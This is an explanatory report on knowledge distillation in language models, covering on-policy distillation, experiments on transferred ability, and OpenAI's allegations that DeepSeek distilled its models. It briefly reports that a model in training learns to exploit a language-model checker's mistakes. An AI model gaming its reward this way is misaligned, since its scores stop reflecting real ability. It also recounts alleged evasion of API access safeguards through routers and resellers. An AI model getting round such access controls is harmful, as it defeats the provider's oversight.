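Fine-tuning on a teacher's text has a weakness that gets worse on longer tasks. In training the student continues text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. After a mistake the teacher would never make, the student is in a situation its training data did not cover, and another mistake becomes more likely. In imitation learning, which trains agents to copy an expert, a student that errs on a small share $\epsilon$ of steps along the expert's path can accumulate errors in proportion to $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps on its own path. A task ten times as long can therefore bring a hundred times the error. If the expert corrects the student on the student's own path, the errors grow only in proportion to $\epsilon L$. Lambert treats this as more of an analogy for language models, whose errors are differences in probability, not simply right or wrong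 moves.

Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who rarely gets into the positions a novice does. It likens reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and finding out only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of it. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. The quantity to minimise is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

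$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}$ means an average over texts that the student writes. Each token gets a reward of $\log p - \log q$. Suppose a half-trained student continues the milk sentence with "cup" 60 percent of the time and with "bowl" and "violin" 20 percent each. Under the teacher's ordinary probabilities, "violin" gets a reward of −4.4, "bowl" gets −1.4 and "cup" gets +0.5.

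In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model had to work out how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a much larger model of the same family, gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the preceding text. Reinforcement learning would have marked the whole attempt as a failure without locating the mistake. The teacher's more detailed feedback saves computing power. Alibaba reported that on-policy distillation gave its Qwen3 model a better mathematics score than reinforcement learning did, using a tenth of the GPU time.

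The divergence is called "reverse" because fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, averaged over what the teacher writes. Minimising the forward divergence pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, even if the student is too small to do it all well. The reverse divergence is measured only on what the student writes, so the student can converge on one of the teacher's ways of solving a problem. But it cannot teach the student something the student never produces. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tuned its student on 400,000 prompts with answers from an open-weight reasoning model before starting on-policy distillation.

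A closed service is usually unsuitable as the teacher in this method because it returns text it has written itself, while the developer needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. The two models must also share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, or their probabilities will refer to different units. Developers therefore use their own models or open-weight ones as teachers, usually from the student's own family. The nearest substitute is to have a closed model grade the student's answers through an API, but this gives only one or a few scores for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

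### The multi-teacher recipes of 2026

Developers have found that training a model further in one skill can damage another. Reinforcement learning on tool use, for example, can lower scores in science and mathematics. Several developers now train separate specialists and use on-policy distillation to combine them. The student writes an answer, and the specialists score its tokens. With several teachers $p_k$, the objective becomes a weighted sum:

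$$\sum_k w_k(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_k)$$

The weights $w_k(x)$ add up to one and depend on the prompt, so the coding specialist can receive all the weight on a coding prompt. Lambert notes that this lets each group in a large organisation train its own expert.

Yumo Xu found versions of the method in four technical reports from January to April 2026, on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and DeepSeek-V4. According to brenchcc's *OPD*, MiMo uses it to combine experts in mathematics, code and conversation, while GLM-5 uses it to recover abilities that the model lost during several rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4 uses it to replace the usual stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks entirely. The online primer *Knowledge Distillation* also lists full-vocabulary distillation among the steps for DeepSeek-V4. This technique compares probabilities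 for every possible token, not just the one the student wrote.

Some developers use a single, larger in-house teacher, as Google did for the open-weight Gemma 3, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). A model can also be its own teacher. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained Composer 2.5 this way from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A judge looked for common bugs in the model's work and inserted a hint wherever it found a bug. Training then moved what the model wrote without the hint toward what it wrote with the hint.

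When a technical report credits distillation for a model's abilities, the teacher may therefore not have been Claude or GPT. The specialists' initial training data could still have included text from a closed model. Each later stage of training makes it harder to tell how much of the final model's ability came from that text.

### The dispute over distillation through an API

In June 2026 Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, argued that distillation through an API is impossible. Nathan Lambert and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. The dispute was about what "distillation" means.

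Sanfilippo was right if "distillation" means soft-label distillation, as Lambert had acknowledged in Interconnects four months earlier. Output-based distillation, however, is possible and common. In a lecture, also from June 2026, Lambert gives both meanings and says that people who talk about Chinese models distilling from GPT or Claude mean the output-based kind.

Sanfilippo, known online as antirez, has used the word in the second sense too. He wrote in an early 2025 blog post that some of DeepSeek-R1's abilities were "easily distilled into smaller models via SFT". SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, uses only the teacher's text, though DeepSeek also had R1's probabilities. Kim and Rush had already called training on a teacher's translations "distillation" in 2016, before the dispute with China.

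The accusations against Chinese developers concern text collected through accounts, so the second meaning is the relevant one.

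## What experiments show about how much ability transfers

Researchers measure the effect of output-based distillation by fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's text and comparing the student's test scores before and after. In 2023, students picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. Since late 2024, when teachers began to write long reasoning traces, students have made large gains in mathematics and coding. How much a student gains depends heavily on what it already knew, and the gains often do not extend to other tasks.

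### The imitation models of 2023

In early 2023, a popular way to build a cheap chatbot was to fine-tune Meta's language model LLaMA on answers from OpenAI's models. Stanford's Alpaca was built this way, as was Vicuna, which was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 as a judge and put its quality at 90 percent of ChatGPT's. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

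Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested that conclusion on student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They collected up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output from public sources, without using the API. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than before they were trained on ChatGPT's output, and training on more of it did not help.

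The crowd workers had apparently been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time before training and 81 percent after. In one example, a student model's explanation of a machine-learning method matched ChatGPT's layout and confident tone but was completely wrong.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20 percent of the factual questions correctly before imitation training and 15 percent after training on the broad collection of conversations. After training on just 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs of the same kind as the test, it answered 27 percent correctly, close to ChatGPT's 31 percent.

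Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has from pretraining. Imitating a better-informed teacher may teach a student to guess, because it is trained to give confident answers to questions it knows nothing about. Switching to a larger base model (the pretrained model before fine-tuning) raised scores far more than adding ChatGPT text to the fine-tuning data did, so they advised open developers to work on better base models instead.

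### Learning from reasoning traces

OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, reasoned at length before answering, checking their steps and backing up after mistakes, but customers saw only a summary of this reasoning. In *O1 Replication Journey*, the Shanghai Jiao Tong study that Reuters later reviewed, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) prompted an o1 model to expand its summaries into full solutions, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of them.

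The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, while o1-preview solved 12. A one-problem lead means little. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) also points out that the teacher was a different model, o1-mini, which solved 21. The comparison left out the student's score before training, so it does not show how much the student improved.

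In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did report a starting score, and they needed far less data. They collected 59,000 questions and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate reasoning traces for them. They discarded most of the questions that two Qwen models could already answer and picked 1,000 hard and varied ones. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The student solved 8 AIME problems before fine-tuning and 15 after, while its teacher solved 18. The student solved 17 when the researchers kept it from ending its reasoning early by adding the word "Wait".

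Only 53.6 percent of the teacher's solutions in the thousand-example set were correct, and training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain. A set that small, with so many errors, cannot teach much mathematics. The student had probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the traces showed it how to work longer and check itself. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' earlier account of fine-tuning, although base models had much more to draw on by 2025.

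More data helps some student models. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. The student's average over 12 tests rose from 24 percent to 55, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 8 percent to 53. But its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, fell from 13 percent to 10. In more than 1,000 smaller experiments, they found that collecting up to 16 answers to each question helped, while none of their methods for removing bad answers gave a significant gain. QwQ-32B was also a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests.

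### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Before-and-after scores cannot show what a student might have learned without a teacher. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, made that comparison with DeepSeek's own model as the teacher. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples that R1 had generated, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Separately, they trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science tasks. The scores are percentages:

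| Test | Qwen-32B, reinforcement learning | Qwen-32B, distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation scored higher on every test. Guo and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still do worse than distillation. They added that going beyond existing models may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

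In other comparisons, distillation had a smaller lead or none. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a test in which the French developer Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model once by distillation and once with reinforcement learning alone. The distilled version averaged 60.7 and the other 58.9, a gap of 1.8 points, compared with 13 in DeepSeek's test. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the student model in DeepSeek's test. The version distilled from R1 averaged 91.4 percent on reasoning tests, while one that other researchers had trained with DAPO, a newer reinforcement-learning recipe, averaged 93.6. The third, trained with a weaker recipe on easier questions, averaged 85.1. The choice of recipe and questions therefore mattered more than the choice between distillation and reinforcement learning.

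The size of the student matters too. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME for models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but large gains for models of 32, 230 and 671 billion. Reinforcement learning is therefore a weaker alternative to distillation for small models. A result from a 7-billion-parameter student is little evidence of whether a developer with a model a hundred times larger needs a teacher.

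Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to a distilled model. In the comparison by Guha and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9 percent, while two models that other teams made by training it further with reinforcement learning averaged 51.6 and 52.9 percent.

### A small student with frontier teachers

Most of these teachers were open-weight or belonged to the student's developer. Allouah and colleagues instead used three commercial models to teach Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The training sets had about 5,000 problems each:

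| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Nearly all the gain on GSM8K came from the reasoning traces. On MATH, training on final answers alone produced most of the gain, and the traces added 1 to 5 points. In another comparison, summaries of the reasoning helped the student less than full traces but still produced a real gain, while bare answers were generally the least useful.

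Part of the difference comes from the tasks. In one GSM8K problem, a plane has 12 rows of eight seats, passengers may use only three-quarters of each row, and the model must work out how many seats stay empty. Each step is simple arithmetic, which a 3-billion-parameter model can probably do already, so it mainly has to learn to write the steps out in order. MATH requires algebra, geometry and number theory, and a student model that lacks these will not learn them from 5,000 examples.

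A limit on trace length probably also held the MATH scores down. In the main experiments, which used a 7-billion-parameter open-weight teacher distilled from R1, Allouah and colleagues cut off each trace at 1,024 tokens. That is plenty for a word problem but often too little for a competition problem. Under this limit, the teacher scored 87 percent on GSM8K but only 62 percent on MATH. In DeepSeek's own test, the same model scored 92.8 percent on 500 MATH problems. If the limit also applied to the commercial teachers, many of their MATH traces would have been cut off before the solution was complete.

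A starting score below 1 percent on grade-school problems suggests that the untrained model was failing to give its answers in the expected form, so some of the gain may come from learning that form rather than from better mathematics.

The small open-weight teacher did about as well as the commercial Claude and GPT models at training a student this small. Training on its traces brought the student to about 57 percent on GSM8K and 15 percent on MATH.

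### The capacity gap and the scaling law

A stronger teacher can even produce a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied it at Apple by pretraining many students on teachers' token probabilities. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and saw up to 512 billion tokens. The researchers measured each model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting ordinary text, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1 percent:

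$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ the teacher's. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text. $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

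The formula adds the teacher's own loss to a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket makes the penalty smaller when the student is larger or trains on more text. The factors before it make the penalty larger as the teacher improves relative to the student, because a much better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore helps the student at first, but beyond a certain point the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls. The teacher's size does not appear in the formula because it matters only through the teacher's loss.

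Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining for the same computing power only under two conditions. The student's training budget must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher must already exist or have other uses. With enough text and computing power, ordinary training always catches up. A follower that distills from a rival's model easily meets the second condition, because the rival has already paid for the teacher. But the law describes pretraining on the teacher's full probabilities, so it applies to fine-tuning on purchased text only by analogy.

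Fine-tuning experiments have also found that the model with the best scores is not necessarily the best teacher. Models trained on QwQ-32B's outputs did better than those trained on outputs from the stronger R1, and a 2026 follow-up to OpenThoughts found the same pattern. The capacity gap is one possible reason, though the teachers also differed in how they wrote their solutions.

The benefit of matching a teacher's probabilities may also shrink as the student grows. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching them raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student's score on olympiad mathematics by 4.3 points and a 1.7-billion-parameter student's by 2.6. A 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing, though it started at 48 percent and had plenty of room to improve, and an 8-billion-parameter student lost a point. The gains in programming also shrank, from 3.7 points for the smallest student to 0.6 for the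 largest.

### Tasks outside the training data

Huang and colleagues tested how training on their mathematical examples affected other abilities. After the bilingual training, Qwen2.5-72B's scores on two tests of general answer quality rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. It also became slightly less likely to agree with a user's false claims. Its factual knowledge did not improve. Its score went from 10.6 percent to 10.4 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and from 69 percent to 63 on a Chinese test of facts. Its average safety score fell from 94.3 percent to 93.0.

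A larger teacher can make such losses worse. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned agent tasks from specialist teachers. Fine-tuning on text from 8-billion-parameter teachers recovered 99.3 percent of their performance on those tasks, but the student lost 14.8 points on unrelated tests. It lost only 5.4 points with teachers of its own size. Two versions of on-policy distillation from the larger teachers recovered less, between 73 and 79 percent, but the student lost only 1 to 3 points on unrelated tests. A developer with only API access to a teacher is limited to fine-tuning on its text, the method that caused the larger losses here.

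More varied training data spreads the gains across more tasks. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of a teacher model carrying out tasks on a computer. In most of their experiments the teacher was Z.ai's open-weight GLM-4.7. The student's average score on seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8 percent to 44.8 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, its score rose from 29 percent to 54 percent. It also improved on tests the researchers had not used to choose their data, including one on financial work, where its score rose from 9 percent to 44 percent. On Aider Polyglot, a coding test, it gained only 3.5 points.

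Their smaller experiments show how much the choice of tasks matters. They made 95 training sets, each with 10,000 examples from a different source of tasks, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on each. The student trained on one set of software bugs scored 32 percent on the bug-fixing test and 6 percent on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line terminal. The one trained on questions from a computer-help forum scored 13 percent and 11 percent, and the one trained on the lowest-ranked set scored zero and 0.4 percent. Training on a mix of the best four sources produced good scores on both tests. Anyone distilling a frontier model for agent work therefore needs good tasks to give it, as well as access to it.

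### When a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues thought that imitation models were roughly limited by their teachers, and Huang and colleagues warned of a ceiling for developers who rely on distillation. Such a limit holds fairly well when the student learns only by copying. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports that even on-policy distillation from several specialists usually leaves the student no better than each specialist in that specialist's own field. The student may still be better overall than any of the specialists, since none of them is good at everything.

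To surpass its teacher, a student needs something besides the teacher's example, such as a better base model. Busbridge and colleagues included teachers smaller than their students, and in some runs the student ended with a lower loss than its teacher. Their formula cannot reproduce this result because it always adds a positive penalty to the teacher's loss. Reinforcement learning can also take a student past its teacher, because a checker rewards correct answers even if the teacher would not have found them.

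Changes to the training objective sometimes work too. *Learning beyond Teacher* proposes reward extrapolation, which amplifies the teacher's reward signal so that the student moves past the teacher in the same direction. The results depend on the teacher. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that reward extrapolation with one of Xiaomi's MiMo models as the teacher averaged 44.4 percent, 6 points below ordinary on-policy distillation.

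The same paper has one of the clearest cases of a student surpassing its teacher. With a new variant of on-policy distillation, a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1 percent on six tests, while its teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged 73.8 percent. Ordinary on-policy distillation and reward extrapolation both left the student below the teacher. The teacher's size overstates its advantage, because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The method also required the teacher's probabilities, so the result is not evidence that a student trained only on Claude's text could surpass Claude.

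### Large students and private methods

The two largest student models in these experiments have 70 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2024 or early 2025. The largest student in the 2026 experiments has 32 billion, while R1 has 671 billion. Sequoia Capital does not estimate how much Kimi K2.5's data contributed to Thinking Machines' Inkling.

Results from small students could either understate or overstate how much a large student gains from distillation. A large student has a stronger base model and is closer to the teacher in capacity, so it might learn more from a few good traces, as Qwen2.5-32B did from a thousand. But its performance also starts closer to the teacher's, and it responds better to reinforcement learning, so it has less to gain from the teacher.

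In most of these experiments, fine-tuning on the teacher's text was the last step before testing. According to Lambert, it is only the start of post-training for models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. An early advantage from the teacher's text could grow in the later stages, or it could disappear if those stages would have produced the same skill without it.

Outsiders can seldom check what a model was trained on, because even developers that publish their weights say little about their data. DeepSeek-V4's technical report is more than 50 pages long but has only two paragraphs on the training data, according to Raoof and colleagues. A direct test would be to run full post-training twice on the same large base model, once with a closed model's text and once without. None of these experiments did that with a model anywhere near the frontier.

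## What OpenAI alleged about DeepSeek, and what DeepSeek answered

DeepSeek was the first Chinese developer to face a widely publicised accusation of distilling American models. The accusation is that people at DeepSeek collected outputs from OpenAI's models, that DeepSeek trained on those outputs, and that the training made its models materially better. OpenAI says it observed the collection but has published little of its evidence. Much less is known about whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs. The best evidence on whether they improved DeepSeek's models comes from DeepSeek's own experiments, which suggest that R1's mathematical reasoning is mainly the result of reinforcement learning.

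### The accusations

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained base. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. American share prices plunged, partly because R1 seemed so cheap to develop. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost at about $6 million for the base model and $294,000 for turning it into R1.

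According to Just Security, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. After R1 came out, the two companies began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, gives a stronger version of events, in which both companies claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT.

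David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. He also attributed some of DeepSeek's success to "squeezing more juice" out of older chips.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and used the models to grade answers and filter training data. The allegation therefore covered training as well as collecting outputs, since developers grade and filter answers in order to train on them. The committee published OpenAI's statement without the supporting records.

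OpenAI made its most detailed accusation in a memo to the same committee on February 12, 2026. It said DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI wrote that it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers, which pass requests on and so hide their source. OpenAI also wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from American models automatically for distillation, and it pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers.

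Bloomberg reviewed the memo, but its report doesn't say how many accounts or requests were involved and gives no example prompts. Anthropic did give a figure later that month, attributing about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

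The memo also contains little about R1. By Bloomberg's account, it warned about how DeepSeek was training R1's successor, so it could be entirely accurate and still not explain how DeepSeek made R1. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, nevertheless responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". The US agencies' advisory of September 2026 is more relevant to the timing because, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it dates the start of the extraction to late 2024, when DeepSeek was finishing V3 and working on R1.

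Even if OpenAI attributed the accounts correctly, automated access has uses other than training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in two tests of open-ended answers. Such tests need far fewer requests than a training set, so they would not account for the large volumes Microsoft saw. Still, an account and some code for sending prompts do not alone prove distillation. The prompts would be better evidence, because someone building a training set asks for different things from someone running a benchmark.

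### R1-Zero

In written testimony to the House committee in 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. As evidence, he cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. If he meant the R1 paper, its account is rather different. It is mainly about R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained to find out whether reinforcement learning could produce reasoning without worked examples to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version published in Nature, describes the method in detail.

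DeepSeek started from V3's base model, V3-Base. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer or working code, and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. This stage involved no teacher model, even for grading. DeepSeek avoided using a language model as the checker because a model in training learns to exploit such a checker's mistakes.

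The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the 16 attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

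V3-Base succeeded often enough for this to work. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to go back over its own reasoning. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at about that point, which may explain part of the increase.

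### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and the model did badly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in several stages, beginning with a few thousand worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these came from R1-Zero's correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results.

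After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from the partly trained model and kept only correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some taken from V3's fine-tuning data. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the rewards for general answers came from models trained partly on V3's judgements.

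The scores show which abilities R1-Zero already had and which came later. The o1 column is for the version OpenAI released in December 2024:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
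| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | not given |

In mathematics and science, R1-Zero was already about as good as o1, so R1's later training data cannot explain why DeepSeek caught up in those subjects. The later stages mainly improved coding and general answers. If DeepSeek used undisclosed text from OpenAI, these are the abilities that text could have improved. V3 was already fairly good at both, and R1 reused some of V3's fine-tuning data, so any OpenAI text in that data could have influenced R1 too.

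However, R1's largest gain in general answers probably came from the final round of reinforcement learning. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 during that round, which added no new answers to imitate. The judgements used to set the rewards came from DeepSeek's own model.

### What DeepSeek told Nature

Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025 after peer review, which was unusual for a major language model. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They acknowledged that the base model, like most others, had trained on AI-written text from the web.

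In the enlarged version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers write that they pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But they noticed that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. They also deny intentionally adding OpenAI's text during the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining.

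These statements cover only the pretraining data and the reasoning examples. They do not rule out text from OpenAI among the 200,000 other examples or in V3's fine-tuning data. They also do not address whether DeepSeek had OpenAI's models grade or filter data for other projects. OpenAI's claim about grading and DeepSeek's statement about reasoning examples could therefore both be true.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no examples from OpenAI, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested to him that its method worked well enough without them.

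Replication is good evidence that a developer *could* reach R1's level this way, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek did, since a company can have a working method and still train on the outputs of another company's model. The replicators started from pretrained models, whose training data probably also included many of ChatGPT's answers from the web.

In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review. This is true of its algorithms, which others can run for themselves, but DeepSeek disclosed less of its data. It uploaded fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data for the reviewers, but the published paper promises the public only samples. Even the full set might not show whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, because a correct solution to a mathematics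 problem doesn't show which model wrote it.

### A model that calls itself ChatGPT

Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, though many took it as proof.

A language model has no separate knowledge of who made it, so when asked its name, it gives the answer its training made likely. V3-Base's training text ran up to July 2024, about twenty months after ChatGPT came out. By then people had posted many ChatGPT conversations online, including some in which the chatbot gave its name. A model trained on those pages could learn to answer "ChatGPT" even if nobody at its developer had ever opened an OpenAI account. A model trained on answers bought through the API could learn the same thing, so the mistake does little to show which of the two happened.

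Developers usually correct this with fine-tuning examples about the model's identity, and DeepSeek included some in R1's data. A wrong name suggests that the correction was incomplete. A right name would not rule out distillation, because anyone distilling on a large scale could delete every mention of ChatGPT with a simple text search.

OpenAI could make a stronger case by comparing V3's output with OpenAI's own logs. If V3 reproduced long, unusual passages that OpenAI had sent only to suspicious accounts, that would be evidence that DeepSeek had trained on text those accounts collected.

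### Whether R1 could have learned from o1

If R1 copied its reasoning from an OpenAI model, that model was probably o1, released four months before R1. DeepSeek could not have bought o1's full reasoning traces, but the Shanghai Jiao Tong study had shown that customers could get detailed solutions from an o1 model. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning.

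*DeepSeek-R1* says that it took o1's test scores from official reports because o1's API was hard to access from mainland China. That is weak evidence against distillation, since OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek employees used routers and resellers to get around this difficulty.

The dates are better evidence. V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so it cannot have included o1's answers from the web. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base. If DeepSeek has described these steps accurately, R1-Zero was not trained on any of o1's output, yet it scored within two points of o1 on the AIME.

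DeepSeek also ran a test that depends less on its account of V3. It applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. On the 2025 exam, whose questions were not yet public when Alibaba released the model, it scored 18.1 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for Alibaba's version. So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that has had no chance to learn from o1. But the gains were much smaller than R1-Zero's, and the test does not rule out help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already common on the web.

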